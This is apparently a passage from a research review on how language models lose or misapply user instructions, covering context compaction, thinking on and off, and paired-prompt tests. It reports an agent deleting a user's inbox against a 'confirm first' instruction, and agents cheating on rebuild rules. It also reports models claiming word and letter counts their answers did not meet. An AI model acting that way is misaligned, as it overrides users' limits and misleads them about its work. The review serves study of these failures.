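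The position of the question also affects performance. Lee, Jo and colleagues normally put the question last. When they moved it ahead of the random chats, performance fell further than with any other arrangement, because the models tended to respond to the last message instead of the question. An instruction at the start of a long session is similarly separated from the model's next action by everything that happened in between.

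A long session can also remove the instruction altogether. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the surrounding software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In some designs, the summary replaces all earlier messages, including the user's first one. Others keep the original request, as in *RECAP* (2026), where the summary comes after the task prompt.

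An agent that breaks an early rule may have failed to use a rule that is still in its context, or the rule may no longer be there. The user may not be able to tell which happened, but anyone who can see the text the model received can check. If the rule is missing, more careful reasoning is unlikely to recover it.

### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often summaries keep a user's rules. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" near the start of sessions of about 100,000 tokens, then had various systems shorten the sessions. On average, the shortened versions still contained the instruction 17% of the time.

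That average includes two methods that do not write summaries and kept almost no instructions. One of them retains only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose an instruction from the first turn. Among the systems that write summaries, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of instructions, depending on the type of session. More instructions survived in shorter sessions, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one type. Stating the instruction late, repeating it or calling it important also helped, but none of these guaranteed that it would survive.

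Many of the test sessions were separate conversations joined together, which may make an inserted rule look like a stray remark. The team therefore also tested 126 constraints that developers had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Stronger models get better results, but still not good ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no solution derived from the original. The rules appeared only in the first message, which the summary replaced. All the models had thinking turned on, and the request for a summary asked for constraints that should persist.

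The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. A rule missing from one summary can't be recovered in the next, so the losses add up. The rise may also partly reflect which models wrote the later summaries, because the GPT models left out the most rules and could go through 15 to 28 summaries in a run. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. All three models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

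Ordinary performance scores do not reveal this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the scores hardly depended on how early the software started summarising. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but no file contained the rules.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. About 81% survived, far more than the 17% in the other study, partly because many of the constraints described the product, which a summary has to cover for the work to continue. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A different judge model put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the kinds of instruction is wide.

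Summaries can also add plans the user didn't request. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend requested. The summary gives the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent then sends every title it has found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. After the summary, the agent can't tell an invented plan from the user's actual request. The paper also surveys 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries, most of which ask for decisions and next steps.

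### An inbox deleted without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. One incident can't show how often this happens or how often a lost instruction is the cause, so Wang and colleagues built a controlled version.

The team asked an agent running GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced the session with a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to continue that did not give it permission to delete anything. The team ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five versions of the message.

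No agent deleted an email before the summary. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included it. The difference is large, though the sessions are not fully independent because they share seeds. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

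The team then repeated the 100 sessions with the same summaries and inboxes, but restated the instruction in the message after the summary. Agents deleted emails in 13 sessions, less than half as many as before, so the missing instruction had caused most of the problem in this experiment. But the agents in those 13 sessions had just received the instruction, so having it in the context did not guarantee that they followed it. If the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, the context also contained a plan that conflicted with the instruction.

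Wang and colleagues also tried a more general repair. A small model reads each of the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, one of which broke an instruction, models chose the permitted answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. But the question came immediately after the list, where an instruction is easiest to use, so the result does not show that a model would still follow the instruction after another hundred steps of work.

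Lost rules also don't explain every violation by an agent. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first summary, while all three rules were still in the context. They suggest that violations could even cause rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

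## Instructions about the form of the answer, with thinking on and off

Some constraints concern only the form of the answer, such as "use no commas". They are clear, they don't conflict with a familiar answer to a famous puzzle, and a program can check them. Much of the research on whether thinking helps models follow such rules uses IFEval, a public test of 541 prompts. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test with 25 types of rule, such as writing at least 400 words, using only capital letters or ending with an exact phrase. Each prompt contains one to three rules, for a total of 834 across the test.

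Scoring by instruction gives the share of all rules that the model followed, while scoring by prompt gives the share of prompts in which it followed every rule. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs, no capital letters and no commas, a reply that breaks only the comma rule scores two thirds by instruction and zero by prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish strict from loose scoring. Under loose scoring, a reply can pass after the program removes its first line, its last line or the asterisks that mark bold text. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is a text without commas" on a line of its own can therefore pass a check for commas. But loose scoring can pass a reply that really breaks the instruction, for instance when removing a line brings an overlong reply under its word limit.

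### Asking a model to reason first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval, ranging from a Llama with one billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model once normally and once with a prompt telling it to think step by step about the constraints before answering. The paper gives the number of models as 15 in one place and 14 in another, but its results table lists 13.

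Reasoning lowered the scores of 12 of those 13 models when each instruction was scored separately under the loose criteria. Scores fell by an average of 5.6 points across the 13. Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, and only Mixtral improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%. The team also used ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts in which some rules depend on others, so failing one can mean failing the rest. Every model did worse on ComplexBench with reasoning, although DeepSeek-V3 fell by only 0.1 points.

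Most of these were ordinary models asked to write out their thoughts, not reasoning models with thinking on. The request gave them an extra format to follow. Built-in thinking did much less harm. With it on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval, a difference of three or four rules out of 834, and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, but R1 also had further training.

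The team then read through the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome and found four common patterns:

- Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or putting quotation marks around the whole answer.
- It helped with unusual demands on words and characters, such as using the letter q six times. In one case, a cover letter had to end with an exact phrase that had no full stop, and the model left out the full stop only when it reasoned first.
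- It hurt when the model concentrated on the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters.
- It hurt when the model added something meant to be helpful, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

The printed examples of harm are less convincing than the list. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat a request and then write a hotel advertisement, using no commas in either. With reasoning on, it repeated one more sentence of the request than with reasoning off, and that sentence contained a comma. This looks more like a conflict between two instructions than neglect of one.

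In the other example, the model had to write a haiku in Italian, again without commas. The haiku has none, but the team scored the reply as a failure because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. A user who wanted only the poem would have been satisfied. If the team scored other replies the same way, some of the measured loss comes from treating the reasoning as part of the answer.

### Choosing when to reason

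Li, Yu and colleagues tried four remedies. The first was to add worked examples to the prompt, based on failures they had found and corrected. Across the 13 models in their table, the examples lowered the average IFEval score by about 9 points compared with reasoning alone, although the researchers describe the gains as modest. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 77.3% to 44.5%.

The second was self-reflection, in which the model checks its finished answer against the rules and revises it if necessary. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3% on IFEval and helped most of the other models, but it made two of the smallest ones worse. It also lowered the scores of most models on ComplexBench, and it requires a second run for every prompt.

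The other two remedies were ways to decide when the model should reason. One asked the model to decide from the prompt, but gains on IFEval were only moderate because models chose to reason too often. The other used a separate classifier, trained for each model on half of the prompts, to predict whether reasoning would help. On the other half, it improved the scores of nearly every model, raising Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7%.

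All these gains are relative to a model that always reasons. The classifier looks much weaker against a model that never reasons, which is a more useful comparison. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models scored higher with no reasoning than with the classifier, though some of those differences are small and the classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts. Still, for most of these models, the simplest remedy was not to ask for reasoning. Self-reflection did better than the classifier, beating no reasoning in 7 of the 13 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 92.1% with self-reflection and 90.6% without reasoning.

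### Qwen3 with identical weights

The best evidence on built-in thinking comes from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, June 2026). It tests five Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking on and off. The weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and the user's prompt are the same in both settings. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its answer.

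Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so a comma in them could not count against the answer. The same comparison on four of Tencent's Hunyuan models shows whether the results hold for another model family. The table gives strict scores by prompt, and its last two columns show the share of prompts that went from fail to pass, or from pass to fail, when thinking was on.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
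|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
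| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking lowered the score of every Qwen3 model by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged, so the results for one family don't generalize to the other.

The averages also understate how many results changed, because gains and losses offset each other. Turning thinking on changed the result for 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models and 19% to 24% in the Hunyuan models. With Qwen3-14B, about 26 prompts went from failing to passing and about 29 went from passing to failing, a net loss of three.

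Some of these changes are probably due to chance. One stray character can decide a result, so even a trivial rewording of the prompts would presumably change some results in either direction. Senthil Kumar did not measure how many. The changes are therefore informative only if they follow a pattern, and Senthil Kumar looks for one in the type of rule.

### Counting rules and exact rules

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule into three groups by how thinking affected the Qwen3 models' performance on them. With thinking on, the models mostly did better on the five types labelled Planning, which involve keeping track of the whole answer, such as rules on the number of words, the frequency of a letter or the number of highlighted sections. They consistently did worse on the nine labelled Precision, which require an exact form, such as no commas, all lower case, an exact ending or a word-for-word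 copy of the request. The remaining eleven, labelled Neutral, showed no stable pattern.

These are the changes in the share of rules followed when thinking was on, in percentage points:

| Group of rules | Qwen3, all five sizes | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −8.5 | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
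| Neutral | +0.6 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

The Qwen3 column is weak evidence by itself, because a group made up of the rules that got worse will always show a loss. The Hunyuan columns do test the grouping, since Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at those models. All four Hunyuan models improved on the Planning rules and got worse on the Precision rules, even though their overall scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen3's.

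The labels are less reliable than the pattern. Rules about the number of sentences, bullet points or paragraphs also need counting and planning, but they ended up in the Neutral group. The grouping also differs in places from *When Thinking Fails*, which lists word limits among the rules that reasoning hurts and quotation marks around the answer among those it helps. Here, word counts are a Planning rule and quotation marks are a Precision rule. A reader therefore can't safely predict how thinking will affect a new rule by deciding whether it sounds like planning or precision.

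Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact rules, because every extra sentence is another chance to write a forbidden comma. The typical Qwen3 answer hardly changed in length, except with the smallest model, but a few became much longer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 30%, the loss on Precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6. With limits of 20% and 10%, the loss was 1.8 and 2.3 points. The gain on Planning rules stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points.

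This matching may remove too much. It discards the pairs in which thinking changed the answer most, and only 24% of the pairs remain at the 10% limit. A violation can also change the length, since an answer that fails to repeat the request is shorter. The true effect of thinking on exact rules, apart from length, could be larger than two points.

### Rules that the trace mentions and the answer breaks

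Senthil Kumar tested whether answers break these rules because the trace never considers them. A small model trained to rank search results scored every stretch of a trace for how well it matched a description of the rule, and the trace's score was the highest of these. In a check, the model gave the correct rule a higher score than a randomly chosen one in 49 of 50 cases.

For Planning rules, the score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was about 0.15 for Neutral rules and −0.05 for Precision rules, although a second way of measuring relevance gave 0.21 for Precision. Among Planning rules, the average score was highest in the cases where thinking had turned a pass into a fail. There were only 39 of these cases, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had simply overlooked the rule.

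In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. In its reasoning trace, it planned 150 words for each poem. It claimed a word count of 300 at the end of its answer, but the poems contain only 247 words.

Qwen3-4B had to write a form for evaluating an employee called Clarissa, using the letter i fewer than six times. In its trace, the model goes through the planned headings letter by letter. The answer ends with a note that the total is five, but the letter actually appears 69 times.

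Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, where the model plans for the rule but doesn't carry out the plan. The poems fit that description well, but in the Clarissa example the plan itself was wrong. In its trace, the model counts an i in "Teamwork", which has none, and only one in "Proficiency in tasks", which has three. Language models work on tokens instead of letters, so counting letters is often difficult for them. In both the poems and the Clarissa example, the model accepts the constraint but carries it out badly, which is the fourth failure described at the start.

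### Copying activity from one setting to the other

The study's last experiment uses activation patching. As a network reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Patching replaces some of these numbers with ones recorded in a different run, to see whether the outcome changes. Senthil Kumar applied it to 215 cases in which a model had followed a rule in one setting and broken it in the other. For an answer that contained a comma only with thinking on, the steps are:

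1. Run the prompt with thinking off and record the activations.
2. Run it again with thinking on, but overwrite the activations in one part of one layer with the recorded ones while the model reads the prompt.
3. Let the model write its trace and answer as usual, and check for commas.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and for both main parts of each layer.

Thinking on was the successful setting for Planning rules, so Senthil Kumar copied in the other direction for those. At least one patch restored the rule in 52% of the 156 Precision cases and 31% of the 59 Planning cases. Precision cases were easier to restore in all four model sizes tested. Senthil Kumar cautiously interprets this to mean that the information needed for exact rules is often present before the trace begins, whereas the gains on Planning rules depend more on the trace.

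However, the patches should not have changed anything. Qwen3 reads from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The text in the two settings is identical up to the empty thinking block, and the patches cover only the tokens both settings share, so the recorded activations should match the ones they replace, apart from rounding.

If so, the restored cases come from tiny rounding differences or from some other difference between the original run and the repeat. That would explain why the restoration rates for the two parts of a layer differed by at most 1.2 points. It might also explain the higher rate for Precision cases, because those repeats ran with thinking on, and a small difference can grow more over a long trace.

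For now, the experiment is poor evidence about where a model stores a rule. About half of the Precision failures could disappear after a change that should have had no effect, so many of the original flips may have been unstable. Repeating the runs without any patch would show whether they were.

### Rules attached to mathematics problems

IFEval prompts mostly ask for short pieces of writing, which need little reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow instructions when they also have a hard problem to solve. Its test, MathIF, adds one to three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary school exercises to competition questions. Typical rules are to answer in Chinese, use exactly three bullet points or end with a specified phrase.

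None of the 23 models did well on MathIF. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed 67.1% of the individual rules and followed every rule in 50.7% of the prompts. On IFEval, the same model passed 76% of prompts with thinking on. MathIF prompts have an average of two rules each and IFEval prompts about 1.5, so the difference is not due to the mathematics alone.

Adding the rules to the prompt also made 21 of the 23 models solve fewer math problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

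Fu and colleagues also found that models followed fewer rules when their traces were longer. But harder problems produce longer traces, and the models followed fewer rules on harder problems, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. A second experiment gives better evidence. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop thinking, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often this happened, the fewer rules the model followed, even on the easiest problems.

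That result comes from a single small model, and the IFEval studies found no such effect. Li, Yu and colleagues report that the correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score ranges from −0.18 to 0.15 across models. Senthil Kumar found that longer traces went with slightly more success on Precision rules and slightly less on Planning rules.

When the software repeated the rules at the end of the trace, just before the answer, both models followed the rules better but became less accurate in mathematics. Qwen3-32B followed all the rules in 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, while its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point in rules followed and dropped from 51.9% to 30.0% in mathematics.

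Since MathIF has no comparison with thinking off, its low scores don't show that thinking caused the violations. (Fu and colleagues also studied how training affects instruction following, which a later section covers.)

### Rules for the trace itself

A user can also give instructions about the trace, such as to keep it short or write it in Spanish. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open-weight models, using 300 questions and six kinds of rule. They excluded closed models, whose developers do not release the full traces. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with the rule applied to the trace and once with it applied to the reasoning in the visible answer.

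On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of visible answers. The best model, an always-thinking version of Qwen3-235B, followed it in 25.0% and 78.7%. No model ever wrote its trace entirely in capital letters or in JSON when asked to.

Even these low scores include some cases where the model would have followed the rule without being told to. The easiest rule was to reason in a given language, and every model followed it at least 27% of the time. But 14 of the 52 prompts with that rule asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would also score 27%. DeepSeek-R1 followed the rule on all 52, though, so a model can control at least this feature of its trace.

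Kwon and colleagues then told each model when its trace had broken the rule and let it try again. This raised the average by 16.6 points, although every model stayed below 45%. Part of the gain came from the word limit, which is easier to meet on a second attempt because the model tends to think for less time. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples raised its score from 11% to 27% but slightly lowered its accuracy on the questions. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is difficult here because one local mistake can lose the reward for the whole trace.

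Breaking a rule about the trace often matters less than breaking one about the answer. A user who never sees the trace is unaffected if it breaks a rule against commas. Such failures matter more when someone relies on the trace, for instance to limit costs or to check the model's work automatically.

### Results on newer models

None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026. The closest is *The Instruction Gap* (January 2026), which counts how often models violated instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,094 violations with thinking on, 9% fewer than the 1,202 it had with thinking off. The paper also states that thinking models consistently did better than the others, but its figures contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731 violations, fewer than the thinking models Gemini 2.5 Pro (756) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061).

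Turning thinking off may not have the same effect in every model, since a model can still reason in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests for this in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and models from OpenAI and Google. If a model keeps reasoning with thinking off, comparing the two settings will understate the effect of reasoning, whether good or bad.

IFEval is also becoming less useful for testing strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already followed more than 90% of the test's rules in early 2025, and developers have had access to the prompts since 2023. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a harder successor, IFBench, with 58 types of rule. No one seems to have published a comparison of thinking on and off for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 on either test. In the models researchers have compared, whether thinking helps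 with rules about form depends on the rule and the model family.

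## How to test whether a model uses a constraint

When a model answers "drive" to the car wash question, it may have used the constraint that the car has to be at the car wash. It may instead choose driving whenever that is an option, or choose whichever option looks safer. All three methods produce the correct answer, so repeating the question would not show which one the model used.

A second prompt can distinguish a model that takes the car into account from one that always prefers driving. If the person instead wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, still 50 metres away, the car can stay at home and the sensible answer is to walk. Only the first model will switch its answer from "drive" to "walk".

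This method, the minimal pair, comes from linguistics. A model that has learned English grammar should assign a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are" than to "the keys to the cabinet is". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with introducing such pairs for systematic tests of language models in 2018. By 2020, a collection called BLiMP contained 67,000 of them. Tests of constraints compare a model's answers to two prompts instead of the probabilities of two sentences.

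### Scoring both prompts

In the current version of *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They use two rates:

- pA is how often the model chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint holds (A stands for "active").
- pR is how often it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint (R stands for "removed").

A high pR means over-application, which is acting on a constraint that does not hold in the case at hand. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

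S = pA − pR

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is zero. Selectivity is also zero for a model that always answers "walk" or picks by coin flip. It reaches 1 only when the model always answers "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two kinds of prompt. Accuracy on the removed prompts is 1 − pR, so:

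balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A test that uses only prompts where the constraint holds reports pA. It overstates balanced accuracy by:

pA − (1 + S) ÷ 2 = (pA + pR − 1) ÷ 2

For GPT-5.4, pA is about 0.92 and pR about 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy about 0.81. The one-sided score of 0.92 is therefore about 0.11 too high, which is half the difference between how often the model over-applies a constraint (31%) and how often it misses one (8%). The one-sided score would be too low for a model that missed constraints more often than it over-applied them.

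Selectivity weights both errors equally, which may not suit every use. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. For a medical or legal question, the needless precaution might be the worse error. Two models with the same selectivity can also fail in opposite ways, so a report should give pA and pR as well.

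### How CORE-100 works

The team's earlier Heuristic Override Benchmark contained pairs of prompts, but the prompts in a pair differed in more than the constraint. In one pair, a person needs a car wash before a road trip tomorrow in the first prompt and a gift card for a friend's birthday in the second. This changes the occasion as well as the need for the car, so either change could cause a different answer. In a sample of 100 such pairs, the prompts differed in length by about ten words on average.

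Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with much more closely matched pairs. One small edit removes the constraint and leaves the goal, the options and the format unchanged. The two versions differ in length by at most two words, and by 0.25 words on average. In a pair invented here for illustration, someone needs tyres "fitted to" their car in one version and "ordered for" their car in the other. Only 4% of the sampled pairs from the older benchmark would have met the new limits on length and similarity.

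Each scenario comes in four versions:

- **Active.** The requirement applies, but the prompt does not state it.
- **Removed.** The edit means that the requirement no longer applies.
- **Explicit.** This is the Active prompt with a clause that states the requirement, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry.
- **Salience control.** This is the Active prompt with an irrelevant clause in the same place, matched to the Explicit clause in length and grammar.

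The irrelevant clause is a control, since adding any sentence might change an answer, perhaps by drawing attention to the couch. If the Explicit version helps more than the control does, the clause's content must be responsible. The clauses state facts and never recommend an action.

Twenty trained raters determined the correct answers by judging the scenarios. Each version received five ratings, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. At least four of the five raters had to prefer the constrained action in the Active version and the other action in the Removed version. Two other people compared the prompts side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

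Of 141 candidates, 24 failed these checks or had a flawed premise, and the team dropped another 17 once it had enough. Some of the excluded candidates relied on debatable constraints. For example, household bleach can chlorinate a pool, and many jewellers replace watch batteries. Candidate A1-001, which has the same number as the older benchmark's main car wash scenario, failed validation even after a rewrite, so the famous car wash question may be harder to turn into a fair pair than it looks.

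The team registered its plan and froze the analysis code on 10 July 2026, which limits the freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. It later logged five changes. The most important one lowered the minimum average rating for how natural the prompts sound from 4 out of 5 to 3, because the scenarios averaged only 3.6 to 3.8. The team based that decision on the ratings alone.

The Removed prompts sounded less natural than the Active ones, with average naturalness scores of 3.3 to 3.6 against 4.0 to 4.2. As the altered puzzles showed, a model may treat an odd condition as a mistake and answer the more familiar question. This could explain some of the measured over-application.

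### Ten models and the human raters

Each model answered all 400 prompts seven times in July 2026, choosing between two options whose order varied across scenarios. The table sorts the models by selectivity. The last three columns are calculated from the two published rates using the formulas above.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement by pA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
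| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| *Human raters* | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
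| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |

One-sided accuracy overstates how well all ten models perform and changes their order. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would rank first on pA alone, but it over-applied constraints often enough to finish fourth. DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth. Some adjacent models score so closely that a different hundred scenarios might reverse their order.

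The same pattern appears when each scenario is scored by the model's most common answer to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 of the 100 scenarios and gave the constrained answer to both prompts in the other 19. GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63, gave the constrained answer to both in 29 and missed the constraint in 8.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters, but this doesn't show that it handles such questions better than people do. The raters' majority view set the correct answers, so a model that reliably gives that view will beat the average rater, who sometimes disagrees with it. The human score is also too high, because the team kept only the scenarios on which these raters agreed. A fair comparison would need new raters for the finished set.

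Models still struggle with the kind of requirement in the car wash problem, where an object has to be present. In the 16 scenarios with this requirement, they chose the constrained action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time. Models over-applied requirements about as often in these scenarios as in the rest, so the weakness is specifically a failure to apply the requirement.

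Accuracy on the Active prompts about presence varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on all of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on 96%, GPT-5.4 on 47%, and Llama 4 Scout on 28%. All of GPT-5.4's errors on the Active prompts were on those about presence.

Stating the requirement mainly helped the models that had been missing it. The clause stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points, GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 and Qwen3-32B's by 11, compared with the irrelevant clause. No other model gained more than 7, and most had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most about two points. The team added these clauses only to prompts where the requirement applies, so the gains don't show whether models over-apply it.

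### Prompts that looked like remedies

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise pA, which will look like an improvement in a one-sided test. Li and colleagues therefore tried four short instructions on both the Active and the Removed prompts, with four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, to break the goal into steps or resources, and to imagine that the most salient resource or place was absent. The last one nearly reveals what the test measures, so they treated it separately in the registered plan. The table gives the change in selectivity.

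| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

The first three instructions give twelve comparisons. If none of them had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. The team corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The smallest p-value, 0.0032, became 0.038 and passed, but the second, 0.0102, became 0.112 and failed.

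Breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 was the only comparison that passed, with a gain of 0.041. That model was already among the most selective. Six of the twelve changes were negative.

Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's pA by only 0.004 but its pR by 0.049, a difference that a one-sided test would have missed. The team attributes the smaller gain to the model already being near the ceiling. But GPT-5.4 was missing more than half of the questions about presence, so it had room to improve, and listing conditions hardly helped.

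Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine the resource absent was far worse. The model still chose the constrained action when it was needed, but it also chose it in 43% of the Removed prompts, up from 12%.

On the older benchmark, telling models to list conditions had seemed to help. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%, where a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. The project page by Li and colleagues calls this instruction goal decomposition and still describes it as a "zero-cost fix".

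Llama 4 Scout's gain came entirely from prompts without the constraint, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts with the constraint, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The instruction was meant to help the model notice constraints, but by this measure it made the model worse at noticing them.

That explanation does not work for GPT-5.4, which improved on both kinds of prompt in the older benchmark. The two benchmarks give conflicting results for this model. They differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and the experiments can't show which difference causes the conflict. CORE-100 is the better test of selectivity because its pairs are stricter, but a user who wants open-ended advice may care about both results.

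Jo's STAR framework has never been tested with paired prompts either. The correct answer was "drive" in every trial, so a prompt that made Claude always recommend driving would have scored just as well. The correct answers did describe the task as getting the car to the car wash, which is some evidence for the framework. We would learn much more from a few trials with the gift card.

The same goes for the impossible tasks of Wu and colleagues. They report that three general instructions, such as checking first whether a task is feasible, substantially raised the pass rates of two models. They also show how to split a gain into two parts:

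change in pass rate = (failures rescued − successes lost) ÷ all requests

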